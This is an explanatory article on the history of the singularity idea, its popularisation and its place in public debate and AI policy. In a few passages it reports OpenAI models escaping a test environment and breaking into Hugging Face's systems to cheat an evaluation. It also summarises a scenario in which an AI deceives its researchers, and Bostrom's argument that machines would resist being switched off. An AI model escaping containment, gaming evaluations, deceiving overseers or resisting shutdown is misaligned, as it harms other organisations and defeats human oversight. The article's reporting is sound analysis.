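# The Singularity in Public Debate and AI Policy

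## What the singularity is and what a policy agenda is

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which people can no longer foresee or steer technological change, because machines more intelligent than people drive it. Mathematicians and a science fiction writer developed the idea into its present form between the 1950s and the 1990s, and politicians, civil servants and company heads have since discussed it in hearings, official reports and speeches. A policy agenda is the short list of problems on which officials are working towards a decision, and many well-known ideas never get onto it.

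### Ulam, Good and Vinge

The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to history in *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary of his friend, who helped found game theory and modern computing. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as before. This sentence is Ulam's paraphrase and the only record of the conversation. It doesn't mention thinking machines or make clear which of the two men chose the word.

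The machines came from another line of thought. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". The same timeline dates a first version of the intelligence explosion to 1959, in the work of the statistician I. J. Good. The version that everyone cites came six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly as follows:

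1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

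The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so Good did not mean this as a plea to stop. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000. *Good 1964*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, reprints the passage with the two sentences that people usually leave out when quoting it. In them, Good finds it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction makes the point, and adds that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously.

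The argument depends mostly on step 4. A machine that designs better than people do may still be unable to improve much on itself, and the same is true of its successor. The philosopher David Chalmers made this gap easier to see in *The Singularity* (2010), which splits the argument into three premises: there will be AI of human level; if there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person; and if there is that, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. To get from superhuman AI to vastly superhuman AI, Chalmers needs what he calls a proportionality thesis, which is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

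How intelligent the machines become depends on whether the percentage gain holds steady from one generation to the next. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one that built it, then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. Chalmers gives an example of how the thesis might fail, in which a gain of 10 per cent leads to a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every generation still improves on its maker, but the total improvement never passes about 21 per cent.

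Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that research normally yields shrinking gains because researchers in any field find the easy ideas first. Drug companies won approval for more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and for fewer than one in the 2000s. Chip makers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold. The chip case arguably supports both sides, since capacity kept doubling because the industry kept adding people and money, and machines that do research would also add to the supply of researchers. The two sides mainly disagree about whether that added supply would outpace the growing difficulty of the problems, and Thorstad acknowledges that several models on the opposing side already account for falling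 productivity.

Later writers have also asked which parts of the work machines would have to take over. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes an explosion that runs on better software alone, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that needs AI to improve chip production as well. Software has the shortest delays, since developers only have to train new models, while chip production has the longest, since factories take years to build. Factories are also hard to hide, so governments would have far less time to react to an explosion in software alone.

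The third statement, which popularised the word, came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematics professor at San Diego State University and science fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He described the event as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He compared it to evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such experiments faster still would be roughly as far ahead of people as people are of animals. He reported that writers of technically careful science fiction already faced "an opaque wall across the future", because their most diligent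 extrapolations now ended in something they could not describe.

Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence but thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and AI only one way to reach it. Others were large computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He argued that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and feared it, because automation's economic and military advantages are so great that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Chalmers leaves more room for prevention. His conclusion holds only "absent defeaters", which include disasters, a lack of desire to build the machines, and active prevention.

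### Three claims under one word

The three texts make different claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, sorted them in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), and his division is still the most useful one:

- **Accelerating change.** Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up from century to century. In its strong form the claim adds that progress follows smooth curves, from which one can read off when particular inventions will arrive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is its best-known advocate.
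- **Intelligence explosion.** Once technology improves on human intelligence, the improved minds improve intelligence further. The strong form adds that each gain sets off more than one further gain of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction.
- **Unpredictability.** Minds greater than human ones will make a future stranger than people now can picture. In the strong form, nobody can predict anything about that future without being as intelligent as the minds that shape it.

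Yudkowsky observed that the modest versions of the singularity idea support one another, while the strong versions conflict. For example, anyone who extends today's chip trends to describe the computers of 2099 assumes that people can forecast past the arrival of superhuman minds and that those minds would not speed up the trend.

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature and found the same three main groups among them. Hardly anybody thinks one of the nine, infinite progress in a finite time, is plausible. Sandberg also noted that some critics wanted to drop the term. Chalmers reserves it for Good's mechanism and considers general talk of rapid and unpredictable change a loose use. In a very strict use, speed and intelligence become infinite. If machines double their own speed with every two years of work as they experience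 it, the doublings take two calendar years, then one, then six months, and the endless series fits into four years. Chalmers grants that physics rules out an actual infinity and expects such a process to stop at whatever the physical limits are.

A person can hold any one of the three claims and reject the other two. In a simple example, a single score measures skill at designing machines, and the best human engineer scores 100.

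Someone who believes only in accelerating change might expect human engineers to keep doubling the speed of computers every two years, making them about a thousand times faster in twenty years. The machines would remain tools with almost no design ability. Change would accelerate without any machine improving itself, and the forecast would be a simple extrapolation of the trend.

A singularity defined only by unpredictability could come about through what Sandberg calls a linear takeover. Suppose machines score 10 for engineering ability today and human engineers raise that score by 3 points every year. In thirty years the machines match the best human engineer, and then they surpass them. Progress has not accelerated and no machine has redesigned itself, but the most capable designers are now machines whose next move people cannot predict. Sandberg adds that this might still come as a surprise,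 because people are poor at distinguishing the lower levels of machine ability, so steady progress looks like no progress until it nears the human range.

Someone who believes only in an intelligence explosion might think that technology in general has been slowing down for decades, and still expect one laboratory to build a machine that scores 101 and redesigns itself, getting 10 per cent better each time. They need not accept that the outcome is unknowable. A spectator who can't guess a chess champion's moves can still predict that the champion will beat a beginner. Similarly, someone who knew the machine's goal might foresee much of the result.

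Population forecasts from the last century show the risk of extrapolating from accelerating change. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model, which Thorstad recounts, extended the curve to an infinite population in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the projection Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100. The curve had fitted past growth well, but it could not be used to predict when the conditions behind that growth would end.

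The three claims also support different government policies. Accelerating change, if true, is a reason to make regulators quicker and forecasting better. An intelligence explosion would be a reason to focus on particular laboratories, machines and chip factories. Unpredictability is a reason to act early, since nobody can plan for what follows the singularity, but in its strong form it also makes it hard to tell which early actions would help. Speakers rarely specify which claim they mean. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived, he described it as part of one exponential curve with no single tipping point. This description fits accelerating change, but a listener who had Good or Vinge in mind would have heard a much larger claim.

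### AGI, superintelligence and existential risk

In political speech, related terms such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence often stand in for the singularity. AGI is a system that can do any intellectual task a person can, and a superintelligence is a system far better than the best people at nearly all such tasks. Both terms describe a level of ability, and neither implies how fast the system arrives or what happens next. AGI could arrive and then improve slowly, for the reasons Thorstad gives, in which case there would be no singularity. Superintelligence could come from decades of steady human engineering, without an explosion. Chalmers notes that self-improvement could in principle begin below the human level, in a system with a specialised skill for improving systems like itself, so an explosion could start before AGI.

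Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A singularity could instead have a good outcome. Chalmers's list of possibilities includes cures for all known diseases and an end to poverty, as well as the end of the human race. The blog essay *The singularity overview and framework* (2012) separates three claims that each need their own arguments: that an intelligence explosion will happen, that it will be dangerous, and that it is inevitable. An official can accept that machines may one day improve themselves and still think the danger is small or easy to remedy.

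The risk can also exist without the singularity. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) reviews recent scenarios in which no machine ever seizes power. AI systems take over jobs, then much of culture, then the routine work of the state, and institutions slowly stop serving human interests until nobody can reverse the process. Jedlička doubts these scenarios, mainly because they show societies sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas history suggests that people organise, resist and change course. He proposes the term "social singularity" for a break in social life that people bring about because they expect a technological singularity. One of his models is Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, as when customers who believe that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. If he is right, the idea of a singularity could have large political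 effects even if the singularity never happens, and one can look for those effects in ordinary government records.

### Four levels, from attention to decision

An idea can be present in politics to very different degrees, and much of the confusion about the influence of singularity talk comes from treating these degrees as the same. Four levels are enough to distinguish them.

*Public attention* is how much people notice, search for and read about an issue, and how highly they rank it against others. It differs from opinion, since someone who thinks about AI once a year may still tell a pollster that it is dangerous. *Official mention* is a reference to the idea in a law, hearing, report or statement by someone holding public office, whether or not that person endorses it, so a minister who ridicules the singularity has still mentioned it. Vinge's paper comes close to being an official mention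 but does not qualify. Although NASA published it in a volume of conference papers, Vinge spoke as an invited guest, and no office-holder adopted or discussed the idea by publishing it.

An issue is on the *policy agenda* when officials are actively working towards a decision on it, which usually involves assigned staff, draft texts and scheduled dates. A *binding decision* is a law, regulation, order or treaty that obliges someone to act differently, or a budget that commits money. For example, if newspapers write for a month about a program that has improved its own code, the issue has public attention. If a senator reads one of the articles aloud in a hearing, it has official mention, and most stories of this kind go no further. If committee staff then draft a licensing bill and the chair schedules a vote, the issue is on the policy agenda, and if the bill becomes law, there is a binding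 decision.

The scheme adapts an older one by the political scientists Roger Cobb and Charles Elder. Their "systemic agenda", as Maricopa Community Colleges' *Agendas and Agenda Setting* explains, holds the issues that members of a political community commonly think deserve public attention and are the government's proper business. Their "institutional agenda", as *The Policy Agenda* (2025) quotes, holds only the items "explicitly up for the active and serious consideration of authoritative decision makers". Public attention is broader than the systemic agenda, since people may be fascinated by a subject without ever thinking of it as a job for the state, as has arguably been usual with the singularity. Neither of Cobb and Elder's agendas corresponds to official mention, but it is a separate category here because a quotation from a hearing is easy to find and to mistake for proof that a government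 is doing something.

Issues also do not have to move up the levels in order. Officials can settle a technical matter that the public has never heard of, and a law can pass before newspapers cover the issue.

### Kingdon's model and why issues stall

Political scientists have long asked why some issues move up the policy agenda and others do not. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes policymakers at every level as facing far more problems than they have attention and resources for, so only some problems reach the agenda, and some of those never lead to an adopted policy.

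The most widely used account of the selection is John Kingdon's. According to Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, Kingdon developed it from his work on American health and transport policy in the 1970s and 1980s. He set it out in a book of 1984, and DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe its purpose as explaining policy under ambiguity, that is, when there is more than one way to think about the same problem. Kingdon pictured three streams that run side by side, each with its own rhythm:

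- **Problems.** Officials come to see a condition as something they ought to deal with. Mallinson (2024) lists the usual causes: an indicator changes, a dramatic event draws notice, or someone presents a familiar matter in a new light.
- **Proposals.** Specialists in ministries, universities, companies and campaign groups work out measures, often years before anyone wants them. Some are solutions in search of a problem.
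- **Politics.** Elections, changes of government and shifts within institutions give the people in power a motive to act, or take it away.

A change becomes likely when the streams meet in a *policy window*, a short period in which a problem has attention, a workable proposal exists and politicians are willing to adopt it. The streams rarely meet unless people or groups spend time, money or reputation to attach a problem to the solution they favour. Kingdon calls these people and groups *policy entrepreneurs*.

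Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that a remedy has to exist before officials turn to a problem, because their attention often moves to the next problem before anyone has had time to work out options from scratch. Many windows for major change open, they write, but most close unused. A campaign that alarms a parliament without offering a draft policy may therefore lead to a hearing but no change in policy.

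On this account, an issue can stay at one level for years without anybody having decided against it, because one missing stream is enough to hold it there. For much of its history the singularity arguably lacked all three. There are no accident statistics for a hypothetical event and no disaster to investigate, so officials have to rely on signs such as the results of new AI systems, which experts interpret differently. Proposals were scarce too. Vinge thought prevention was impossible, and Good hoped the machine would explain how to control it, so an official convinced by either would have had little to put in a bill. The event also seemed distant in political terms, since Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if it came within the next three American presidential terms. A striking event, a finished draft or a new government can each remove one of these obstacles, which is why a subject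 may seem stuck for decades and then move within weeks.

Kingdon's model is limited as a way to judge influence, because once a law has passed, someone can always claim that the streams met and name the speech or story that supposedly brought them together. An investigator can use the model to decide where to look, but establishing whether a given story made the difference requires working out what officials would have done without it.

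Stories enter politics as *narratives*. A narrative is an account with actors, a sequence of events and a cause, and it implies who is responsible and what should be done. For example, a story in which rival companies race to build a machine and lose control of it leads the audience to conclude that a government should have stopped them. A *frame* is the aspect of an issue that someone emphasizes, such as safety, competition or jobs, and it doesn't need a plot. A technical argument like Chalmers's depends on its premises and may not blame anyone or recommend anything.

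## How the idea passed from fiction and futurism to a general audience

Good published his argument in a yearbook for computer specialists, and for nearly two decades few other people were likely to come across it. The writers who later brought it to a wider public gave the idea a name, then used it in fiction and predicted a date for it, usually leaving out part of the reasoning.

### A problem for novelists

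Vinge first encountered the idea as a problem in writing fiction. In his novella *True Names* (1981), hackers fight a program that grew unnoticed from a scrap of code in an abandoned government security project. According to Popular Science's *The End Is A.I*, a hostile essay on the singularity, Vinge spends only a few paragraphs on how the program became a mind, and films such as *Colossus: The Forbin Project* and *The Terminator* also pass quickly over that step. Good had already tried to reason about how a machine mind might come about.

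Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, and in January 1983 he published the idea in *Omni*, a magazine that mixed popular science with fiction. He later called the roughly 900-word piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes a passage in which he compares the coming change to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Readers with no mathematics could picture a black hole, and the image moved the emphasis from how machines improve to how little anyone can know about the result. In the passage, Vinge worried as a novelist that a realistic story set more than a century ahead now needed an intervening nuclear war to slow progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

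In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge avoided describing the singularity by having his characters sleep through it. They wake in the far future to find human civilisation gone, most likely because of a singularity. The science writer Adam Becker retells this history in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of a book critical of Silicon Valley's visions of the future. He quotes the novel's afterword, in which Vinge told readers that he meant the idea seriously and that they would come to understand the singularity "by living through it".

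Other writers soon had to take a position. In a 2012 lecture quoted in *Encounters with Emergent Deities* (Hipple, 2020), Vinge said that science fiction writers were the first career group to feel the singularity's effects, "whether or not the Singularity actually happens", because many of their readers expected it and wouldn't accept a realistic future without it. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction shows how quickly the meaning drifted. In a 1989 story in the magazine *Analog*, a character explains the singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that trying to keep up overwhelms people. That definition leaves out the superhuman machines, which Vinge considered the essence of the idea. By 1994 a contributor to *Science Fiction Eye* was joking about the idea as an illness whose victims declare whole industries doomed.

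Vinge's 1993 essay reached a different audience when *Whole Earth Review*, a magazine with roots in the Californian counterculture, printed a slightly changed version. The essay presented physical extinction as the worst outcome and immortality as the best, but Vinge found even immortality unsettling. He reasoned that a mind that lives indefinitely has to keep growing, or after a few thousand years it will resemble a repeating tape loop, and that once it has grown enough it may feel little kinship with the person it used to be. Two decades later, he told the radio programme The World that the prospect was still scary because it was "the radical end point of optimism". Most of the people who took up the idea after him focused on either the hope or the danger and neglected the other.

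### The transhumanists and Kurzweil

The Extropians were the first to take up the hopeful side of the singularity. They were a Californian movement named after the opposite of entropy, the physical measure of disorder, and they were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Max More and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. Becker considers the institute's email list more influential than the magazine. Nick Bostrom, then a graduate student in philosophy, was active on the list and later wrote that many people in the mid-1990s first encountered transhumanist views there. Its members argued about the singularity daily, and most wanted it to happen. They were also willing to describe life after it. Vinge usually was not, and when people pressed him, he asked why they thought he had called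 it a singularity.

Ray Kurzweil, already known for his synthesizers, text recognition software and reading aids for the blind, brought the hopeful version to the general public. He set out his forecasts in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which prompted the computer scientist Bill Joy to write a famous warning, and in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). His two main dates are often confused. He predicts that an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029, and that the singularity will come in 2045, when people merge with their machines and multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold. According to the encyclopedia article *Technological singularity*, he chose 2045 because he does not expect machine intelligence to far exceed the sum of human brainpower until then. He kept both dates in a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

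Kurzweil bases his forecast on accelerating change, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. As evidence, he plots milestones from the history of life and technology and finds that the gaps between them shrink. The car, for example, came five thousand years after the horse-drawn cart but less than a century before the Moon landing. He reports the same pattern in milestones from fifteen sources.

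Becker objects that the pattern may come from the way people remember history, since anyone who lists important events will name many recent ones and few remote ones. Suppose a list has one milestone from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which looks like rapid acceleration towards the present, but a scholar who compiled a list the same way in 1500 would have found the same acceleration towards 1500. Drawing on fifteen sources doesn't help much if their compilers all look back from the same point in time. Becker also names events missing from Kurzweil's list that don't fit the curve, among them the invention of gunpowder and the railway. This is a good objection to Kurzweil's chart of historical milestones, but it doesn't apply to trends that people can measure directly, such as the number of transistors on a chip. For those,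 Kurzweil's opponents have to argue instead that the trend will end.

Ray Kurzweil's forecasting record is mixed. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000, and one did in 1997. He also expected medicine to return him to a biological age of forty by 2024. In 2010 he rated his predictions 86 per cent accurate, but some independent estimates were much lower.

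Kurzweil's books became bestsellers when the Extropians' magazine had not, surely in part because he told people what they personally stood to gain. They would be funnier, better at music and able to live as long as they wanted. He hopes to recreate his father, who died in 1970, from fifty boxes of letters and records, his father's DNA and the memories of those who knew him. *Time* ran a long article on him in 2011 under the headline "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". In the same year a writer in the *New Yorker* explained Kurzweil's singularity as the moment when AI becomes as strong as humankind or stronger. That describes his 2029 milestone better than his 2045 one, and it leaves out both the merger of humans with machines and the intelligence explosion. To general readers, the word by then meant little more than that very clever computers would arrive soon.

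### Two institutions, one word

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to bring the singularity about sooner. Within eight months he had begun to doubt that a highly intelligent machine would automatically be benevolent, and he turned to working out how to build one that was. Between 2006 and 2012 the institute ran the Singularity Summits, yearly public conferences that began at Stanford University, where Kurzweil and sceptics such as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter spoke.

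Kurzweil co-founded Singularity University in 2008 with money from Google, Autodesk and other technology firms, and it opened the next year at a NASA research centre in Silicon Valley. It mostly offered short courses, and The World reported a price of $12,000 a week for lectures on fast-growing fields of technology. Its founders presented these technologies as the means to solve "humanity's grand challenges", a message that executives could take back to their companies. The novelist Ramez Naam, who lectured there, disagreed with Kurzweil. He told Popular Science that researchers were building ever better specialised systems and were not moving towards general AI at all. His argument has not lasted, and Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that by the summer of 2026 OpenAI was briefing officials in Washington on a model that, by the company's account,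 had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

At the end of 2012 Singularity University took over the Singularity Summits, and the Singularity Institute soon renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The organisation most worried about the singularity thus left the word to the optimists. Google had meanwhile hired Kurzweil as a director of engineering, at the personal invitation of its co-founder Larry Page.

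### Bostrom, Hawking and Musk

Bostrom, by then a professor at Oxford, wrote the standard statement of the fearful version of the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that high intelligence in a machine is no evidence that its goals are good, and that almost any goal would give a sufficiently capable machine reasons to acquire resources and to prevent people from switching it off. A machine could therefore cause disaster without malice or any desire for power. Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" because, he explained, people had used it in too many senses and it had picked up a utopian, almost millenarian aura. He preferred "superintelligence" and "intelligence explosion" because he could define them.

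Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a dense book of philosophy from a university press, became what Becker calls a surprise bestseller, with an endorsement from Bill Gates. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014 and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that with AI "we are summoning the demon". In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Newspapers around the world repeated these remarks, and far more people must have read them than read Bostrom's book.

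Hawking and three other scientists published a warning about AI in the *Independent* in May 2014, two months before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. They were responding to the Hollywood film *Transcendence*, in which a dying researcher uploads his mind to a computer, and they urged readers not to dismiss the subject as science fiction. Musk named Bostrom's book in his own warning, so it may have influenced him. Hawking's and Musk's fame drew public attention to the idea, but Bostrom's step-by-step argument about goals mostly did not reach the general audience. Journalists often illustrated the story with a picture of the Terminator, a machine with the kind of malice that Bostrom thought unnecessary for AI to be dangerous.

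### From singularity to AGI and back

For roughly the next ten years, people in the industry spoke mainly of AGI and superintelligence. OpenAI, which Musk, Sam Altman and others founded in 2015, made AGI its stated goal. The newer terms were more practical because a company can aim at a level of ability, hire people to reach it and announce progress, but it cannot plan a product around a point beyond which prediction fails. The newer terms also did not imply eternal life. Anyone who searches official records for "singularity" alone will therefore miss much of the idea's history after 2014.

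Altman returned to the older word in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay he published on 10 June 2025. He declared that "the takeoff has started" and described OpenAI as before anything else "a superintelligence research company". He kept a mild form of Good's loop, reasoning that scientists with AI tools do AI research faster, which yields better tools. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", since people still direct the work. He added a second loop in which robots build more robots, chip factories and data centres. He dropped Vinge's wall, however, and expected people in the 2030s to love their families and swim in lakes much as before, and to get used to each new wonder until it seemed routine. He named two tasks, first to make sure that AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term, and then to make superintelligence cheap and prevent any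 single person, company or country from controlling it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanked Altman for setting out his thinking but accused him of trying to convince people that everything would be fine when, by default, it clearly would not. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that Altman never defines the term. The omission matters because a gradual singularity has no date on which anyone could check whether it had arrived.

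Musk, who by Marcus's account had been using the word "singularity" since at least 2017, applied it to several developments in 2026. In January, as his company xAI closed a $20 billion funding round, he said on the podcast of Peter Diamandis, Kurzweil's co-founder at Singularity University, that "we have entered the technological singularity". LaPresse (2026) reports that he described it as a point of no return that leads to an age of abundance. In February, according to Ma (2026), he saw its beginning in a new social network where AI agents talk to one another. On 22 November he welcomed people to the singularity at least twice, once because of a claimed safety improvement in Tesla's driving software and once because "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", according to the forum post *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026). Electrek (2026), an electric-car news site, compares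 the January statement with his earlier forecasts. In 2024 he expected AGI by 2025, and when that year ended without it he moved the date to 2026.

Altman too said that the singularity had arrived, in July 2026, a few days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on an evaluation. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes him as calling the prospect "hugely positive, awesome for the world". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the view of Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, that escaping control would be one part of a singularity, but the AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. The two models had pursued a task that people gave them, and OpenAI could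 shut them down.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, closed a product presentation in May 2026 by saying "we're at the foothills of the singularity". Hours later he told Albergotti (2026) that he and his colleagues had debated the line beforehand, and that by "singularity" he meant "the era that we're in". In June he told an audience at Stanford that people would recognise the foothills only ten years later (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "the AI exponential".

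These announcements were early by Good's definition. Axios noted in August 2026 that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computers, although AI was taking over more of the research itself. The announcements are easier to defend as statements about accelerating change. By then, though, "singularity", which once meant the point beyond which the future could not be predicted, could refer to a car's software or to the present day.

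### Two warnings in 2025

The fearful version found new readers in the same year as Altman's essay. *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published online in April 2025, describes an intelligence explosion month by month. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI agents to speed up its own research, each generation of agents helps build the next, and China steals one of the models. When researchers find signs that the newest system is deceiving them, a small committee must decide whether to continue. Readers can choose between two endings. If the committee keeps racing, the machines eventually kill nearly everyone. If it slows down, people survive, but a handful of them gain enormous power.

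Yudkowsky started out wanting to speed up the singularity, but twenty-five years later, in September 2025, he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller. They argue that because developers train AI systems rather than design them piece by piece, nobody can be sure what a system will end up wanting. In their view, a superintelligence with aims even slightly different from ours would use up what people need to live. They too include a fictional scenario, and they conclude that governments should agree to stop the AI race worldwide.

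Both works attribute events to decisions, whereas Kurzweil's books attribute them to technological trends. In Kurzweil's account, no one in particular brings about the Singularity he predicts for 2045, and no one could prevent it. *AI 2027* includes a company, two governments and a committee vote, so readers can say who should have acted differently and when. That makes the story relevant to policy, but it requires more detail than any forecaster can justify. Its two endings also leave out other outcomes, including the slow, disappointing progress that Thorstad expects.

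### An apocalypse without God

Critics have long compared the singularity to a religious belief. The phrase "the rapture for nerds" comes from the novelist Ken MacLeod and refers to the belief among some Christians that Jesus will take the faithful up to heaven. In 2008 the science journalist John Horgan called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision". Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, developed the comparison in detail in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He writes mainly about Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose writings Kurzweil popularised, and argues that they took the structure of their predictions from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation.

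Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, summarise the thesis in four elements. The believer divides the world in two, with mind, machine and software on the better side and body and biology on the other. He feels out of place in the present world because biological minds learn slowly and die. He expects a glorious new world to replace it, which Moravec calls the "Mind Fire", a civilisation of thinking machines that spreads across the universe. He also expects people to enter that world in new bodies by uploading their minds into machines. In Geraci's reading, technology first creates a paradise on Earth, a counterpart to the thousand-year reign of Christ before the end of the world, and only later does away with biological life.

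Geraci's comparison with religious apocalypse fits Kurzweil closely, down to his hope of resurrecting his father, but it fits others much less well. Good wanted a docile machine that would help people survive, and neither his argument nor Chalmers's requires anyone to despise the body. Yudkowsky and Soares predict an end of the world with no heaven after it. Altman's version has no break between the old world and the new. Vinge anticipated the comparison, remarking in his 1986 afterword that, by an "ironic accident of the calendar", evidence for a singularity was arriving just as the year 2000 stirred up religious expectations. He later told the journalist Kevin Kelly, whom Elon University quotes, that there were many apocalyptic visions around "but mine is very narrow". His was that machines as smart as people would soon lead to smarter ones. Syed Mustafa Ali has criticised Geraci on other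 grounds, for leaving out race and colonial history.

Even if Geraci is right about Kurzweil, Kurzweil may still be right about the singularity, because where a belief comes from does not settle whether it is true. Philosophers call assuming otherwise the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, and chemists accept the ring because it explains their experiments. Kurzweil answers the charge of religion similarly, by pointing to his data on computing power. Refuting him requires showing what is wrong with the data or the inference, as Becker and Thorstad try to do. Popular Science mixes the two kinds of criticism. It mentions that a science fiction writer proposed the theory, which is no evidence against it, and that earlier AI researchers missed their deadlines, which is at least some reason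 to distrust new deadlines.

The idea's origins do affect how much weight its believers' enthusiasm deserves. If people would find a story attractive whether or not it was true, the number of people who believe it is poor evidence for it. The thesis also accounts well for features of the popular versions that the technical argument leaves unexplained. Immortality is not part of Good's five steps, and no year follows from them, but *Time* chose immortality for its headline and nearly every successful popular version includes a year. Readers who knew the older story were already familiar with the idea of a final date, a chosen group and a transformed body. The thesis also helps explain why the same people so often feel both hope and fear, as Vinge did and Musk still does. Beth Singler, whose argument Geraci and Robinson report, traces both to a single anxiety about the future.

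Readers who believe Kurzweil mainly have to stay alive long enough to benefit. He told a crowd at the South by Southwest festival in 2024 that people who were diligent about their health until 2029 would from then on gain more than a year of life expectancy with every year that passed. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, offer individuals no way to protect themselves, so a reader who believes them has to turn to governments.

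## Public attention and how it is measured

Politicians mostly respond to what occupies voters, which is only loosely related to what voters tell pollsters about AI. A poll answer can express a *belief*, such as that AI could cause human extinction, or *concern*, which is how much that prospect troubles a person. Public attention is distinct from both and includes an issue's *priority*, which is how high people rank it when they have to choose between issues. A voter can believe that AI may end humanity, tell a pollster that this is very worrying, and then choose a candidate because of food prices.

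The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) presents a survey of 3,008 registered American voters that the magazine ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In it, 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue. About 2 per cent thought extinction likely and named AI, or roughly one in thirteen of those who expected extinction. Most of the voters who named AI therefore did not think extinction likely, and were presumably concerned about jobs or something else that affected them more directly.

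Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. He compares this to abortion, where polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* didn't show how badly the ruling would hurt Republicans. If he is right, polls of belief are a better guide to how voters would react to a disaster than to what they want from officials now.

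### Search scores

Google Trends, a free service that charts how often people search for a term, is the most convenient measure of attention, but it is easy to misread. Google divides the searches for a term by all searches in the same place and period, then rescales the results so that the highest point on the chart is 100.

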